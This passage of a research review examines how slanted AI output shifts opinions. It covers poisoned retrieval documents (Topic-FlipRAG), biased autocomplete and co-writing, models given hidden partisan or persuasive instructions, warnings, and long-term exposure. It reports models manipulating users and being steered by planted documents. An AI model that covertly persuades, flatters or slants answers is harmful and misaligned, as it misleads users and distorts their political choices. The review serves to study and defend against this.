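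Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle. Benefit summaries most influenced people who knew little about the subject or who trusted AI. Participants could not click on the results, and most finished the study within five minutes, so the experiment measured only immediate reactions. *First Impressions* (2026), a preregistered study of product ratings, also found that people moved their ratings in the direction of an AI summary.

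In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether planted documents could change readers' opinions through a model's answers. They altered a few documents in a database of arguments on public controversies and had two small open models answer questions from it. On a scale from 0 to 2, the answers' stance shifted by an average of about 0.24 with clean documents and 0.49 with altered ones. Answers about binge-watching went from a mix of views to mostly one side.

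The team then had 54 students question such a system, half of them with clean documents and half with altered ones. Each student asked three rounds of questions on each of two topics and then rated their own view from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour).

| Topic | Side favoured by altered documents | Average view, clean | Average view, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should people become vegetarian? | For | 0.45 | 0.61 |
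| Should humans colonise space? | Against | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The paper's claim that users' leanings shifted by more than 16% comes from these differences, which are 16 and 17 points on a 100-point scale, or about one step on the seven-point scale the students used. But the team recorded the students' views only afterwards, so the groups may have differed from the start. With 27 people in each group, chance could also produce large differences. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error on each difference would be about 16 points. Both differences went in the intended direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but their size is very uncertain.

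### Writing with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that argued for or against social media. These people were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, according to Waldron (2023) in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. They were also more likely to express the assistant's opinion in a survey afterwards.

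Several of the same researchers followed this up with two experiments on autocomplete, which suggests the next words as someone types. They reported the results in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025). *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their method. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided, another received suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

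Afterwards, people who received suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided. Reading the list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the information in the arguments does not explain the whole shift. Attitudes also moved among the about 30% of recipients who accepted none of the suggestions.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants, whose opinions the researchers had recorded weeks earlier. The participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The AI's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. Opinions moved towards the AI's position, except in the control group. The researchers did not test whether the change lasted.

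These results may matter for campaigns because users often want help with writing, as Waight and colleagues found in conversations about Chinese politics. But someone who asks for a finished essay and hands it in unread may be less affected than someone who considers suggestions while writing each sentence.

### Models with hidden instructions

For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without knowing that it might be biased. Conversations averaged only five exchanges.

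In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. After talking to the liberal model, Republicans cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. All four changes differed significantly from those in the control group.

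The other task concerned little-known political subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. The biased models moved opinions in most cases. On subjects that liberals usually support, the neutral model moved supporters of both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal model had no further effect. So even a model without partisan instructions can influence people, which makes it an imperfect baseline.

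The largest study tested models that were explicitly instructed to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking with a model for an average of nine minutes. Leading models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

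In the longest follow-up among these studies, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained a month after a single conversation. The experiment did not test what happens when people keep receiving slanted answers.

Such persuasion can also affect what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers recruited 14,779 British adults and had models urge them to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, or to donate to the organisations behind the petitions. The conversations had sizable effects on behaviour, which is useful evidence because people do not always act on the attitudes they report in surveys.

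### Why slanted answers can change opinions

One explanation is that slanted answers present selected information. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight ways of instructing a model to persuade. Telling it to give facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points. The methods that increased persuasion also made the models less accurate, so people may respond to the amount of apparent evidence more than to its quality.

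Fisher and colleagues found further support for this in their budget conversations. The biased and neutral models used similar persuasion techniques, such as repetition and appeals to authority, but differed in framing. The conservative model's responses focused more on security and veterans, and the liberal model's on fairness and people in need. A campaign that publishes accurate but one-sided articles supplies material with this kind of framing.

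Slanted answers may sway users more when they trust the chatbot to be neutral. In a survey after the 2024 British election, 62% of people who had used chatbots for political information considered them politically neutral. In Fisher and colleagues' opinion task, most participants began by asking what the subject was, as they might have asked a search engine, and only about 6% wanted the model's opinion.

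*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this explanation by changing how neutral the model seemed. The participants were 2,144 Americans who believed something that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 tried to change their minds while staying truthful. Some participants had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, and the strongest version of this message reduced the change in belief by 28%. Apparent neutrality therefore explains part of the model's influence, but most of the effect remained without it.

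People may also adopt views that they have helped to write, and psychologists have several explanations for this. Someone may change their opinion to match what they wrote, or infer their opinion from it. Writing one side's arguments may also make those arguments easier to remember. The experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that the process may begin when AI suggestions draw writers' attention as their ideas are forming, and that writers then fit the AI's framing to their own tone and experiences. That study was not designed to establish cause and effect.

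People may not notice the slant. Most participants who received biased writing suggestions thought the AI was reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them. Even noticing a bias may not be enough to resist it. Among people who talked to one of Fisher and colleagues' biased models, 54% recognised the bias, and the model influenced them about as much as it influenced those who didn't. This is weak evidence, because only about 100 people noticed the bias and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

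### Warnings and knowledge of AI

Warnings have helped protect people from persuasion in conversations with AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested them on 3,208 Americans who talked about politics with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5, which had instructions to change the participants' views. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that a model can be instructed to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue.

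Without the warning, opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. The warning cut this shift by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%) and did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general. Telling people which side the model would argue for gave no clear extra protection.

The warning may have blocked an even larger share of the actual persuasion. People who give a high or low rating often give a more moderate one the second time anyway. Because the models usually argued against a participant's starting position, some of the 8.4 points may have come from this tendency rather than from the AI, and no warning could have prevented that part.

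Williams-Ceci and colleagues, however, found that telling participants about the bias in autocomplete suggestions did not reduce the shift in their views, whether they were told before writing or just afterwards. The researchers wonder whether a warning beside each suggestion would work better. Perhaps people find it easier to resist an argument in a conversation than a suggestion for their own text, but nobody has compared the two directly.

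Warnings can also reduce the influence of accurate answers. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the message about bias made people argue more with a model that was correcting their mistakes. Among people who had firmly held a misconception, 34% of the control group abandoned it, compared with 22% of those who received the strongest message. The messages also lowered trust in AI. A political group could therefore benefit from accusing assistants of bias even if it couldn't slant their answers.

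*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified images of tissue samples with help from an AI that had a built-in bias. Warning them that the AI could be wrong made them less likely to pick up its bias. The task had a correct answer, and participants could check the AI's advice against the image, which is usually easier than checking a summary of a political dispute.

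The evidence that knowing about AI protects users from slanted answers is weaker. In Fisher and colleagues' opinion task, Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less affected by the biased models on conservative subjects. Most of the other comparisons showed no clear benefit. People rated their own knowledge, and the researchers could not assign it at random, so another difference between the groups might explain the result. Teaching people about AI and then measuring how much biased models sway them would be a better test.

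### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

A British study found that ordinary chatbots did not leave people worse informed than a web search. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 2,499 eligible voters and estimated that 13% may have used chatbots to inform their voting choice. That estimate depends on how the question was worded. Only 9% listed chatbots among their sources on politics in the previous four weeks, compared with 54% for television.

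The team then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. In the main trial, 1,147 participants researched two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19), using either a chatbot or a search engine. Before and after their research, they rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale.

| | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Change in agreement with true statements | +0.13 | +0.08 |
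| Change in agreement with false statements | −0.18 | −0.10 |

Both methods improved people's knowledge, and the researchers found no evidence that one worked better. Before the trial, they decided to treat any difference between −0.05 and +0.05 in their statistical model as negligible. The estimate was 0.02, but its plausible range ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so they could not rule out a small difference in either direction.

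Another part of the study seems to conflict with the persuasion experiments. When Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for a randomly chosen side or to flatter the user's existing beliefs, participants' views changed no more than with the ordinary model. Hackenburg and colleagues found large effects from models with similar instructions. One reason may be that Hackenburg's control group had no persuasive conversation, while Luettgau and colleagues compared versions of a chatbot. Luettgau's participants were also looking for facts on several subjects, which may have left the model less chance to push a single position. In half of the persuasion cases, the model argued for something the user already believed.

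The study is reassuring about ordinary use but provides little evidence about campaigns. The main trial used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a Mistral model, none of them known for strong political bias. The researchers did not study newer chatbots that search the web, so campaign pages could not enter the answers through search. The topics also have plenty of reliable coverage, unlike the neglected ones on which assistants most often repeat false claims.

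Search is still the right baseline for estimating harm, because someone who doesn't ask an assistant may read a slanted website instead. In NPR's test, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots to challenge false stories. A campaign does additional harm through an assistant only to the extent that the assistant's answer misleads people more than their usual sources would.

### The difference between persuasion and slant

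The experiments used different scales, but their results can be roughly compared by converting them to a 100-point range. The figure for a written message comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word text, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5.

| What people received | Average shift, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Conversation with a leading model told to persuade | 9 to 12 |
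| Written message from a model told to persuade | about 7 |
| One-sided summary above or among balanced search results | about 8 |
| Biased suggestions while writing | up to 12 |
| Answers from altered documents (54 students) | 16 to 17 |

A one-sided summary had about as much effect as a message written to persuade, perhaps partly because the topics differed. Many people have no firm view on artificial sweeteners, so a short text can change their minds more easily than it could on a familiar political issue. The studies also recruited different people and worded their questions differently, so readers cannot use the table to rank the methods.

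All of these treatments were much stronger than what a campaign can usually achieve. Every summary in Xu and colleagues' experiment was completely one-sided, whereas a campaign tilts only some of an assistant's answers. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with accurate but one-sided documents, the largest dose of supporting documents raised the stance score by 0.33, which is equivalent to moving a third of the answers from neutral to supportive.

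If each of those answers shifted its reader by 8 points, the average shift would be 0.33 × 8, or about 2.6 points. With the smallest dose, which raised the score by 0.07, it would be about 0.6 points. This is only an illustration, because it combines different subjects and assumes the effects can simply be multiplied. The effect would probably be smaller with a public assistant on a well-covered subject, because Yang and colleagues' system could use only the documents it retrieved.

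An average shift of one or two points would be hard for a person to notice. If it affected most voters, it could matter in a close election. But only a small share of people currently use assistants for political information, and even fewer ask about any particular dispute.

### Months of repeated exposure

A gradual campaign would expose people to many slightly slanted answers over a long period. None of these experiments tests that, and no published experiment appears to. Most of them measured opinions within minutes of a single session. The month-long follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of an effect remained. It didn't test whether repeated effects add up.

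*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* provides the closest laboratory evidence. People judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. Over 300 trials, they changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed. Repeated contact with the AI also made people's own judgements more biased. These results come from one experiment about faces and may not apply to months of reading about politics.

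How much a campaign could achieve depends heavily on how long the shifts in opinion last. Suppose a person receives one slanted answer a month, each of which shifts their opinion by one point, and 40% of that shift remains a month later. If the rest keeps fading at the same rate, the total levels off at about 1.7 points. If the remaining 40% is permanent, the total reaches 5.4 points after 12 answers. A single follow-up after one month is consistent with both assumptions. People might also stop responding to a repeated message as they get used to it, or gradually come to treat it as common knowledge.

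Studies of older media suggest that long exposure to a slanted source can change how people vote. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of the American channel Fox News in 1996 led between 3% and 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. Those viewers chose the channel and could watch it for hours, while someone using an assistant might see only a few sentences on a subject. To test whether slanted answers have a similar effect, researchers would need to give people slightly different versions of an assistant for several months and measure their views repeatedly, including after the slanted answers had stopped.
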